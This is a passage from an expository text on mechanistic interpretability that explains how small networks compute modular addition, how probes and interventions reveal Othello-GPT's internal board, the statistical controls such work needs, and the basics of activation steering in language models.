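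Patrick Mineault found similar problems in demonstrations that spread online after the male map came out, in which a "fly brain" played video games or controlled a robot. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026), he reports that the virtual fly had learned a single track of the rhythm game and made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome or changed the connections themselves, so the fly's wiring contributed little. He considers a complete loop from the senses to movement, with the connectome left intact, an unsolved research problem.

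Shiu's shuffling test is a useful check on all these models. If a virtual fly walks just as well after someone scrambles its connectome and repeats the training, its walking is no evidence that the wiring is right. A model is less likely to match the activity of particular neurons by accident, especially if the researchers predict that activity before they record it. Even when a model passes such tests, its users still have to explain more than a hundred thousand interacting neurons. Shiu and colleagues could explain the grooming result because they traced it to three neurons, silenced them and saw what changed.

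## A small network that adds, and its nearly complete mechanistic account

A full mechanistic account is a more realistic goal for a small network with a single task than for a simulated fly brain. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained on addition modulo 113 and reported that they had fully reverse-engineered its algorithm. The study became an early landmark of mechanistic interpretability, and other researchers have been checking and correcting it since.

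Addition modulo p wraps round like the hours on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. The network is a one-layer transformer that receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and scores each of the 113 possible answers. An embedding table turns each number into a list of 128 values, four attention heads combine the two lists, an MLP with 512 neurons processes the result, and a final set of weights produces the scores. The numbers reach the network as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4.

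Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the others, so it had only memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*. Memorised answers don't help with new pairs, so the network must have learned a general method.

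### How the network adds

The embedding places each number on a circle. The number a gets the coordinates cos A and sin A, where A = 2πka/p, and b gets cos B and sin B in the same way. The whole number k is the *frequency*, the number of times the point goes round the circle as a increases from 0 to p.

Adding two numbers modulo p then amounts to adding their angles. The network has only the coordinates, but two trigonometric identities give the coordinates of the sum:

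cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

Finally, the output weights compare this point with the position of every candidate answer c, whose angle is C = 2πkc/p:

score(c) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo p.

When p = 7, a = 5, b = 4 and k = 1, the number 5 sits at (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 at (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give the point (−0.22, 0.97), which is the position of 2, and 5 + 4 is 2 modulo 7. The candidates score as follows.

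| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With p = 113, the points are much closer together. For any frequency, some wrong answer is right next to the correct one on the circle and scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, which is only about 0.0015 below the correct answer's score. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies. A wrong answer that is close on one circle is usually far away on another, as the scores for answers off by 8 or 16 show.

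| Frequency k | Correct answer | Off by 8 | Off by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

If all five frequencies count equally, the second-highest score goes to an answer that is off by 16, and the correct answer's lead grows to 2.41. The size of the lead matters because the network converts scores into probabilities by exponentiating them. To give the correct answer a lead of 10, the network would have to multiply the scores by about 6,500 if it used one frequency, but only by about 4 if it used five. Training penalised large weights (a technique called weight decay), which favours using five frequencies.

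### Evidence from ablating frequencies

Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies with a Fourier transform, which splits any pattern into waves. The embedding contained significant amounts of six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of those six. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, made up almost all of the weights leading from the MLP to the scores. Along each of these directions, the MLP's activity closely followed cos(A + B) or sin(A + B), as the algorithm requires.

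So far this is tracking, though unusually specific. The researchers then intervened and measured the effect on the loss, which is lower when the network gives the correct answers more probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly raised the loss, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. When the researchers instead blocked the ten directions, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 of a network that gives every answer the same probability.

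For 433 of the network's 512 neurons, a short formula built from waves of a single frequency captured more than 85% of the variation in activity. Replacing all 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. The other 79 neurons had no such simple description.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method. Each used three or four frequencies, which mostly differed from network to network. As in the crab's stomach circuit, many settings can do the same job, and the account has to include the features they share.

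The researchers also used their account to explain grokking. Throughout training, they measured how well the network did with only its five final frequencies and how well it did without them. The mechanism formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, which had been overriding the mechanism, and accuracy rose suddenly.

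### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the *clock* and reported that similar networks often use a different one. In the clock, the attention heads have to multiply the coordinates of the two inputs. They can do this because a head multiplies the information it moves by an attention weight, and both the information and the weight can depend on the inputs. Zhong and colleagues trained a network with constant attention weights to add modulo 59. Its attention heads could only average the two inputs, but it still learned to add perfectly.

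The average of two points on a circle lies inside the circle, halfway between them. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, like a cut across a pizza. The MLP can work out which line a midpoint is on by using absolute values, without multiplying anything. In this *pizza* algorithm, the score becomes

score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The new first factor depends on how far apart the inputs are. With p = 7 and k = 1, the correct answer to both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 is 2, but it scores 0.90 for 5 + 4 and only 0.22 for 6 + 3.

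The method fails for points on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint does not distinguish the two sums. Using several frequencies makes up for this, because inputs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the network got 32.8% of its answers right, compared with 91.4% when they kept three.

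In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, networks with stronger attention tended towards the clock algorithm and those with weaker attention towards the pizza, though the switching point also depended on the network's width. Some networks seemed to combine the two, and many fitted neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings that formed clean circles, and 12% or less of those with two to four layers did. The other embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add. The well-understood networks are therefore a selected subset, although the 34% comes from a strict cut-off and deliberately varied designs.

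### Opening the last black box

Both studies described what went into the MLP and what came out, but not how its neurons turned one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled this gap for the pizza networks. They found that each neuron responds to a wave shifted by some angle φ, and contributes to the scores a wave shifted by almost exactly 2φ. The neurons' angles are spread fairly evenly round the circle. Adding up the contributions of many such neurons approximates an integral, in the way that thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve:

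∫ ReLU[ cos(S/2 + φ) ] cos(C + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(S − C)

Here S = A + B, the integral runs once around the circle, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The right-hand side is the score the network needs. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, so no single neuron adds the numbers.

Yip and colleagues also explained why the clock formula accounted for 98% of the variation in their pizza network's scores, while the pizza formula, which should have described them, accounted for only 86%. Most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency. This strengthens the correct answer where the pizza method is weakest, so the final scores resemble those of a clock network, and anyone who inferred the algorithm from them would have got it wrong.

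The same pattern appeared in many other networks, but not all. The researchers trained 151, and in 100 of them every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and output. In 78 of those 100, the angle clearly doubled at every main frequency.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked out how the neurons' errors cancel in a simpler network without attention. They describe the process as a majority vote. Each neuron's contribution peaks at the correct answer but also includes errors that depend on its angle. If the angles are evenly spread and every frequency is equally represented, most of the errors cancel and the score of candidate c is proportional to

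−1 + (p/2)[c = a + b] + (p/4)[c = 2a] + (p/4)[c = 2b]

where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true modulo p and 0 otherwise. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the correct answer 2 scores 2.5, the two false peaks at 1 and 3 score 0.75, and everything else scores −1.

He and colleagues derived this for neurons that square their input, but their trained network used ReLU. They justified the substitution with an intervention. ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, and the x parts should cancel across neurons. If so, the trained network should work equally well with |x| or x² in place of ReLU, but not with x or x³. Its accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| and x², and fell to about 4%, the accuracy of guessing modulo 23, with x and x³.

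They also explained how each neuron comes to have a single frequency. At the start of training, a neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. Frequencies that start out larger, and whose input and output angles are already nearly aligned, grow faster, and eventually one dominates. Mechanists would call this an etiological explanation, because it covers how the mechanism arises. The other studies had given only a constitutive account of how it works.

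### One algorithm or several

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm. If nearly identical networks learned quite different algorithms for the same task, as these two had seemed to, findings about one network might not carry over to the next. The team downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, grouped the MLP neurons by frequency, and plotted the combined input to each group. In a true clock, the points for all pairs of inputs should lie on a circle, but in both networks they filled a disc, as expected from the pizza algorithm. The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

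If the later work is right, Nanda and colleagues were mistaken about where the multiplication happens. They placed it partly in the attention heads, and part of their evidence was that formulas containing products such as cos A cos B could stand in for neurons. But applying ReLU to a plain sum of waves also creates such products, so the formulas would fit about as well if the attention heads had only added. The later work does not challenge their account of the circles, the frequencies or the final scores.

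In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose a more general description that covers all these networks. It builds on the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about identifying a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to a group of numbers, and only 10 is in both groups.

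113 is prime, so it has no smaller factors that could give such remainders. According to McCracken and colleagues, the networks use approximate groups instead. At frequency 14, the answers 8 or 16 away from the correct one score almost as well as it does, so they are in the same group. Other frequencies produce other groups, and only the correct answer is in all of them. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of p. They confirmed this for many values of p, in networks with and without attention.

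Almost any two methods look alike if described abstractly enough, so this unification would tell us little if it made no predictions. It does predict the logarithmic growth, but some facts remain unexplained. A network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learns roughly p/2 frequencies. With either a trainable embedding or another layer, it learns only a handful. McCracken and colleagues, who discovered this change, do not know why it happens or how many neurons each frequency needs.

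The same ideas help explain networks trained on related tasks. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that transformers trained to multiply modulo p do so by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number except 0 is a power of 3. To multiply 5 (the fifth power) by 4 (the fourth), one can add the exponents, which gives 9, or 3 modulo 6. The third power of 3 is 6, which is also 5 × 4 modulo 7. Earlier analyses had looked for waves in the ordinary order of the numbers and found all frequencies at once, which suggested a much messier algorithm. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, only a few frequencies remain.

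*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the trigonometric identities in a model that adds numbers shown as images. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports neurons with single frequencies and aligned angles in a generalised form of modular addition. These results do not establish how language models add ordinary numbers.

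### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Researchers called the network fully reverse-engineered in 2023, but a surprising amount was left to discover. In *Compact proofs of model performance via mechanistic interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues proposed a test of how complete an account is. They use the account to prove something about the network's performance on all inputs, and measure how much computation the proof takes.

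One can always prove how well a network performs without understanding it, by running it on every input and checking the answers. A shorter proof has to use structure in the weights, and finding that structure takes mechanistic knowledge. If the account leaves part of the network unexplained, one must either check that part by brute force, which makes the proof longer, or assume the worst about it, which weakens the guarantee. A good account therefore allows a short proof with a strong guarantee. Gross and colleagues tried this on small networks that find the largest of several numbers and have no MLP.

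Yip and colleagues applied the test to the MLP of their adding network. Running the MLP on all 3,481 pairs takes about 228 million multiplications. An ideal proof would need only roughly 69,000 steps, about as many as there are weights and inputs. By this standard, the earlier accounts explained nothing about the inside of the MLP, because they checked its behaviour by running it on every input.

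The integral makes a short proof possible. The curve above the rectangles never has a slope steeper than 2, so a rectangle's height can differ from the curve by at most twice the distance from the point where they touch. Adding these maximum errors over all the neurons, plus a small allowance for angles that are not exactly doubled, gives a limit on the total error that holds for every pair of inputs, without running the network on any of them.

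For the four frequencies in the main network, the proof guarantees that the error is at most 48–70% of the average size of the integral. The true error, found by brute force, is 3–5%. The guarantee is meaningful, since an account that explained nothing could not get below 100%, but the network is at least ten times more accurate than the proof guarantees. Yip and colleagues attribute the difference to their incomplete understanding of the integration. When the rectangles overlap in one place and leave a gap in another, the errors partly cancel, and the researchers know no efficient way to calculate by how much.

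This makes the test stricter than ablation. In the ablations, replacing parts of the network with formulas barely changed its performance, which suggested that the account captured nearly everything that mattered. The proof shows how much of that success depended on running the network on the inputs. A drawback of the test is that a loose guarantee can result from either a poor account or a lack of mathematical skill.

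### Many explanations of one tiny network

A proof can establish that an account is sufficient for some behaviour, but other accounts might be sufficient too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation meets the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability. They used networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

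They began by finding circuits first and interpreting them afterwards. They tested every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. A researcher who stopped after finding one would have had no reason to suspect there were others.

The opposite approach starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. XOR can be computed in at least two ways:

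(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Like the two shop tills, these algorithms give the same answers by different intermediate steps. To decide which one a network uses, researchers rely on *causal abstraction*. They choose a mapping from the activations of particular parts of the network to the values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, under this mapping, changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

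Researchers usually test this by swapping activity between two runs, as in the search for a carry in language models. Suppose the hypothesis is that certain neurons represent the value of "not (A and B)". When both inputs are 1, this value is 0 and the output is 0. When the inputs are 0 and 1, the value is 1. Copying these neurons' activity from the second run into the first should therefore change the first run's output to 1. The share of swaps that produce the predicted output is called the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

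Méloux and colleagues tried only the two algorithms above and found 159 mappings with a perfect score, with each algorithm fitting in many different places. If a perfect score reliably showed how the network works, the network would be using two incompatible procedures at once, in dozens of locations.

Unlike in the crab's stomach, there is only one network here, with every weight known, but it has multiple explanations. We can't reconcile them by saying that they describe the network at different levels, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and the same kind of simplification.

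Several of the 85 circuits might be correct at once, since a network can contain backup routes that each compute XOR. The task also has only four combinations of inputs, apart from some added noise, so a wrong explanation has unusually few chances to fail. An account of modular addition has to fit 12,769 input pairs, as well as the frequencies, the angles and the course of training. Even so, the clock explanation passed many tests before anyone noticed the disc.

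Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers may not need a unique explanation. If the goal is to predict or control a network, any explanation that helps people do so is enough. Researchers who want to know what the network actually does would need stricter criteria, or several kinds of evidence that agree. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each network has one ideal explanation. The XOR results do not refute this view, because such an explanation could exist even if current tests cannot identify it, but they show that a perfect score on those tests is weak evidence of having found it.

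### When the mapping does the work

Denis Sutter and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2025, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The definition of causal abstraction does not limit how complicated the mapping may be, and they proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm. With no such limit, we learn nothing about a network from finding a match. In one experiment they used language models with random weights, which cannot do the task about Mary and John. With a flexible enough mapping, these models still matched the algorithm for the task in 100% of swaps.

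The mapping can do the computing itself. A network's activations usually preserve enough information to reconstruct its input, so a powerful mapping can extract that information, calculate what the algorithm would do, and choose new activations that lead to the desired output. The same worry applies to probes, since a sufficiently powerful one can compute a variable that the network never computes.

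The usual reply is to allow only simple mappings. Distributed alignment search, for example, uses a linear mapping, which can compute little by itself. Most published work has this restriction, and Sutter and colleagues' theorem does not apply to it. They argue that the restriction needs a justification, because it assumes that networks store their variables linearly. If a network stores something in another form, a linear mapping will miss it. Allowing more complicated mappings would avoid this, but nobody has a principled rule for how complicated they may be.

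Another reply is to fit the mapping on some inputs and test it on very different ones, which should expose a mapping that has memorised the right swaps. Researchers could also count the mapping as part of the explanation, so that a mapping that did all the computing would make the explanation longer, much as an unexplained MLP makes a proof longer. Both replies make it harder for such mappings to pass, but neither guarantees a unique answer. In the XOR network, 159 mappings fitted even though they were already simple by most standards.

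Sutter and colleagues' objection applies less to the account of modular addition. Nanda and colleagues calculated the ten directions from the network's own output weights, rather than training a flexible mapping until the algorithm fitted, and found that the activity along those directions followed the cosine and sine of the sum. Because this readout is linear, it cannot multiply cos A by cos B, so the network must have computed that product itself.

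## A network trained on Othello moves, whose internal board can be read and edited

Othello-GPT, with 25 million weights in eight layers, is much larger than the networks that learned modular addition. Its task is to follow a board game. Researchers can work out the correct board after any sequence of moves, so they can check what they find inside the network far more easily than in a language model.

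In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, starting from four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs along a row, column or diagonal, between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a square can switch between black and white many times in one game.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game as a list of squares, such as E3 or D6, with no rules or description of the board, and learned to predict the next move. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without the games that began with C5, one of the four opening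 moves. Its error rate on unfamiliar games was still 0.02%.

### Reading the board

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Probes that used a weighted sum of the activations did badly, only slightly better than the same probes on an untrained network. A more flexible probe, with its own hidden layer, was wrong about only 1.7% of squares.

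*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the flexible probe might have computed the board itself. The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could compute it from the moves alone. The untrained network is partial evidence against this, because its activations also carry some information about the moves, and the same probe could not recover an accurate board from them. But training might have arranged the moves in a form that is easier for the probe to use, without producing an internal board.

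Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of this doubt by relabelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, a weighted sum classified 99.6% of squares correctly.

| Type of probe | Labels | Errors, untrained network | Errors, trained network |
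|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Black, white, empty | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 25.4% | 1.7% |
| Weighted sum | Mine, yours, empty | 63.0% | 0.4% |

(Each figure is for the layer where the probe did best.)

The labels matter because the players alternate. A disc is black if it is mine and the move is odd-numbered, or if it is yours and the move is even-numbered. This is a form of the XOR function, which a probe with a hidden layer can compute but a weighted sum cannot. The suspicion about the flexible probe was therefore probably right in a small way, since the probe seems to have converted ownership into colour, but the network had already computed the ownership.

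The 63% error rate in the table is a poor control. Always guessing each square's most likely state would be wrong only 38% of the time, so that probe was probably badly fitted. Li and colleagues' figures for the untrained network are more believable.

Both teams also knew what to look for. Someone who had never heard of Othello might have missed the board altogether. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) cites a report in which sparse autoencoders, without such guidance, found only 9 of 180 board features.

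### Controls for a probe

Brain-imaging results can be misleading without a proper comparison. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal was significantly related to the task. The analysis had tested a very large number of places without correcting for how many there were. At a threshold of 5%, 10,000 tests on pure noise produce about 500 false positives. Correcting for the number of tests removes them.

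Méloux and colleagues, who found the 85 circuits for XOR, argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that their own field has a harder version of this problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit-finding methods and causal abstraction have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Correcting for the number of tests is often not enough, because a random network scrambles its input but preserves much of the information in it. A probe can therefore do far better than chance even though the network has learned nothing.

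Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the whole analysis on many randomised copies of the network. With B copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

They tried this with 100 randomised copies of BERT, an early language model. Probes on every layer of the trained model could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the randomised copies. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies.

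In a third test, Méloux and colleagues examined the reported finding that language models contain a map of the world. They predicted the coordinates of places from a small model's activations. The embedding table alone, before any layer had processed the names, accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so by the end of the model, but much of the map was already in the embeddings.

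The score from a randomised network shows how much a probe can find without the network having learned anything, and a high one doesn't mean that the trained network lacks the information. Only the difference between the two networks' scores is evidence of what the layers learned to compute. For Othello-GPT's board, that difference is very large.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control in 2019 that tests the probe instead of the network. In a *control task*, the experimenter gives every word an arbitrary label, so that "cat" might always belong to category 7, and fits the same kind of probe to these labels. The network cannot have learned them, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. The probe's *selectivity* is

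selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Flexible probes tend to memorise more, which is another reason to prefer simple ones, although the first weighted sums missed the board.

A probe can pass all these controls even if the network doesn't use what the probe reads, just as neurons in a monkey's LIP can track a choice that the monkey could make without them. To find out whether the network uses its board, researchers have to intervene.

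### Editing the board

Li and colleagues changed one disc at a time. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output changed, for example from a white disc to a black one, and then let the network continue. If the network uses the board, it should now predict the moves that would be legal with a black disc there. For a board with N legal moves, the researchers took the network's top N predictions and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

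The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce, where they reduced the errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The network's training included no games leading to such boards, so it could not have memorized which moves usually follow them.

Nanda and colleagues did the same with simple addition. At each layer, they replaced the activations x with

x + αv

where v is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square, and α sets the size of the push. Flipping a disc this way reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing one reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

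Tracking and steering therefore both succeed with the same directions, which is strong evidence that the board lies on the causal path from the moves to the predictions. The evidence is weaker than it looks from the error counts, because when Li and colleagues changed a disc in one layer, the next layer partly restored it, and they had to repeat the edit in every later layer. Craver and colleagues would also ask whether the altered activations resemble any that occur naturally, which can't be determined by counting errors.

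Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on two games at once. In one variant of Othello, only the two outermost trapped discs flip, and in another, trapped discs disappear. Editing the board in either variant with the directions for ordinary Othello worked almost as well as using the variant's own directions, so the networks had not built a separate board for each game. The researchers changed the activations in all eight layers at once, which they acknowledge may be more than necessary.

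They also trained a network on ordinary Othello and a version with scrambled names for the squares. The directions for the two versions seemed unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical. Rotating one set to match the other raised the similarity to 0.98. Part of that rise comes from the freedom to choose the rotation, since even random directions reach 0.68. The gap between 0.68 and 0.98 suggests that the network represents the same board whatever the squares are called.

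### From the moves to the board

The edits divide the network's task into two steps, working out the board from the moves and the legal moves from the board, but they do not explain how the network does either. Part of the first step is easy because discs never leave the board, so a square is empty if nobody has played there (apart from the four in the centre). Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer copy earlier moves to the current position. The signal for "played" points almost directly away from the probe's direction for "empty", and immediately after these heads a probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy.

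Working out who owns each disc is much harder. An ordinary program would replay the game in up to 60 steps, flipping discs at each step and passing the updated board to the next. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, too few to do this. It also can't reuse the board it worked out for the previous move, because that board is finished only in a later layer than the one that would need it.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, proposes that the network combines many local rules that are usually but not always right. According to one rule, if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. When B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, the rule gives the wrong owner, and the network doesn't correct the mistake until later layers. In many games, the probe's estimate for a square rises and falls from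 layer to layer, as one would expect if many unreliable rules were contributing.

The explanation of how the network computes its board is still far from complete. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, which describes a bachelor's thesis, proposes that attention layers copy the colour of each square from earlier moves. It also develops a theory of how the MLPs work out which discs flip, and then disproves it. The results may be mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out the rules.

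It is also unclear why the network builds a board. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes a "myopic" version of Othello-GPT, whose training rewards the computation at each move only for predicting the next move, not for helping with later ones. Probes recovered much less of the board from this version, so the ordinary network may build the board partly to help predict later moves. However, the myopic network was also worse at predicting moves, which could explain the difference.

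### From the board to the legal moves

The second step is better understood. A square is a legal move if a line of the opponent's discs runs from it to one of the player's own. There are 1,036 such patterns on the board, counting each square, direction and length separately. The 2024 report found 610 neurons that are active almost exactly when one of a few patterns for a particular square is present. In layers 4 to 6, such neurons covered 75% of the patterns. Ablating them in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average and hardly affected other moves. Ablating similar neurons in the last layer instead raised the move's probability by 15%.

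In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search. They fitted each neuron with a decision tree that predicts its activation from up to four checks of the board, such as whether a certain disc is "mine". For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced such neurons with their trees, but its performance fell sharply when they removed the neurons.

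Singh and colleagues also tested whether the rules were specific. They chose a pattern that makes a certain square legal, such as a diagonal, and ablated the neurons whose trees respond to it. On squares away from the centre, the move lost at least 90% of its probability in 34% of positions with that pattern, but in only 8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The rules therefore predict which moves will lose probability. But in most positions with the chosen pattern, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, and the researchers conclude that they have not found all the mechanisms involved.

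Whether these rules amount to an algorithm is disputed. The best guess in the 2024 report is that the network has only a collection of independent heuristics. A reader replied in the comments that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks. If a machine did all the checks at once, they would look like a mass of unrelated rules. On this view, the rules form an algorithm if a short description can generate them all. The 1,036 patterns have such a description because they are all cases of the same Othello rule. The rule about A4 is different because it gives wrong answers that other parts of the network correct.

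The network may also have more than one way to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the board first became fully correct with the layer where the predicted moves did. From about the middle of the game, the moves were often correct in an earlier layer than the board. Late in the game, most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be legal, so a simpler method might be enough. But editing the board still worked then, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may start with a quick estimate and use the board to refine it.

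### Using the board for something new

According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), work on sequence prediction usually says a network has a *world model* if a simple mapping links its internal activity to states of the world. By this definition, Othello-GPT has one. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead test whether a network relies on the world model when it learns something new.

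Different orders of the same moves can lead to the same Othello board. Vafa and colleagues gave each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1 and briefly trained a network to predict the labels from 100 examples. They repeated this with 100 different sets of labels. A network that relied on the board should predict the same label for two sequences that lead to the same board, and should often predict different labels when the boards differ. The researchers scored both tendencies on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. They also trained networks on more natural questions, such as whether the board has more black or white discs.

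| Transformer | Same answer for the same board | Different answers for different boards | Accuracy on which colour leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier training | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75.4% |
| Trained on Othello first | 0.70 | 0.62 | 95.6% |

The transformer trained on Othello predicted legal moves 99.9% of the time, but by the first two measures it relied on the board no more than a network starting from scratch. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such networks rely on heuristics instead. They found that the networks tended to treat two boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When they trained a network to report the whole board, it often got some discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

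The last column of the table supports the opposite conclusion. Learning Othello helped the network a great deal with a question that depends on the whole board, and it also helped with two similar questions, so the network had learned something it could reuse. The second measure may also score the network too low. All the test sequences came from ten-move openings that end in the same position, so many of the boards were similar. A network that represents each square separately might well give similar answers for similar boards, which would lower its score.

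These results are compatible with the accurate probes. A probe shows what one can read from the activations, whereas Vafa and colleagues measured what further training uses, and the activations also contain other information, such as the order of the moves. Also, even at 99.6% accuracy per square, nearly a quarter of boards would contain at least one error if the errors were independent.

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on the orbits of simulated planets, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and looked for a formula that matched its answers. The formula was nothing like Newton's law of gravitation, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

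*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces this kind of failure partly to how much of the past the network can use. A transformer with access to a long history fitted an ellipse to the whole path and continued the curve, much as Kepler described orbits. When the researchers limited it to the most recent positions, it learned a Newtonian model, which calculates the next position from the forces acting at that moment.

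## Steering language models without knowing how they work

An experimenter who edits Othello-GPT's internal representation of a disc can use the rules of Othello to work out which moves should now be legal. Researchers can't check edits to language models this way, because nobody has a list of the variables inside them or of the rules that connect those variables. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes of language models on its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Researchers can still change how these models behave by adding a fixed list of numbers to their activations.

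### Making a steering vector

The simplest recipe needs two sets of texts that differ in one respect, for example cheerful texts and gloomy ones. The experimenter runs the model on both sets, records the activations at one layer, and takes the average for each set. The *steering vector* is the difference:

v = (average activation on cheerful texts) − (average activation on gloomy texts)

While the model generates text, the experimenter adds this vector to the layer's activation x at a chosen strength α, giving x + αv. Nanda and colleagues used a probe's directions in the same way to edit a model's internal representation of an Othello board.

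Suppose a layer has only two units. Two cheerful texts produce the activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), with an average of (4, 1). Two gloomy texts produce (1, 2) and (1, 4), with an average of (1, 3). The steering vector is the difference between these averages, (3, −2). If a neutral text produces (2, 2), steering at α = ½ changes this to (3.5, 1), which is close to the cheerful average. Steering at α = 4 gives (14, −6), which is far from anything the layer produced on the original texts, and its effect on later layers is hard to predict.

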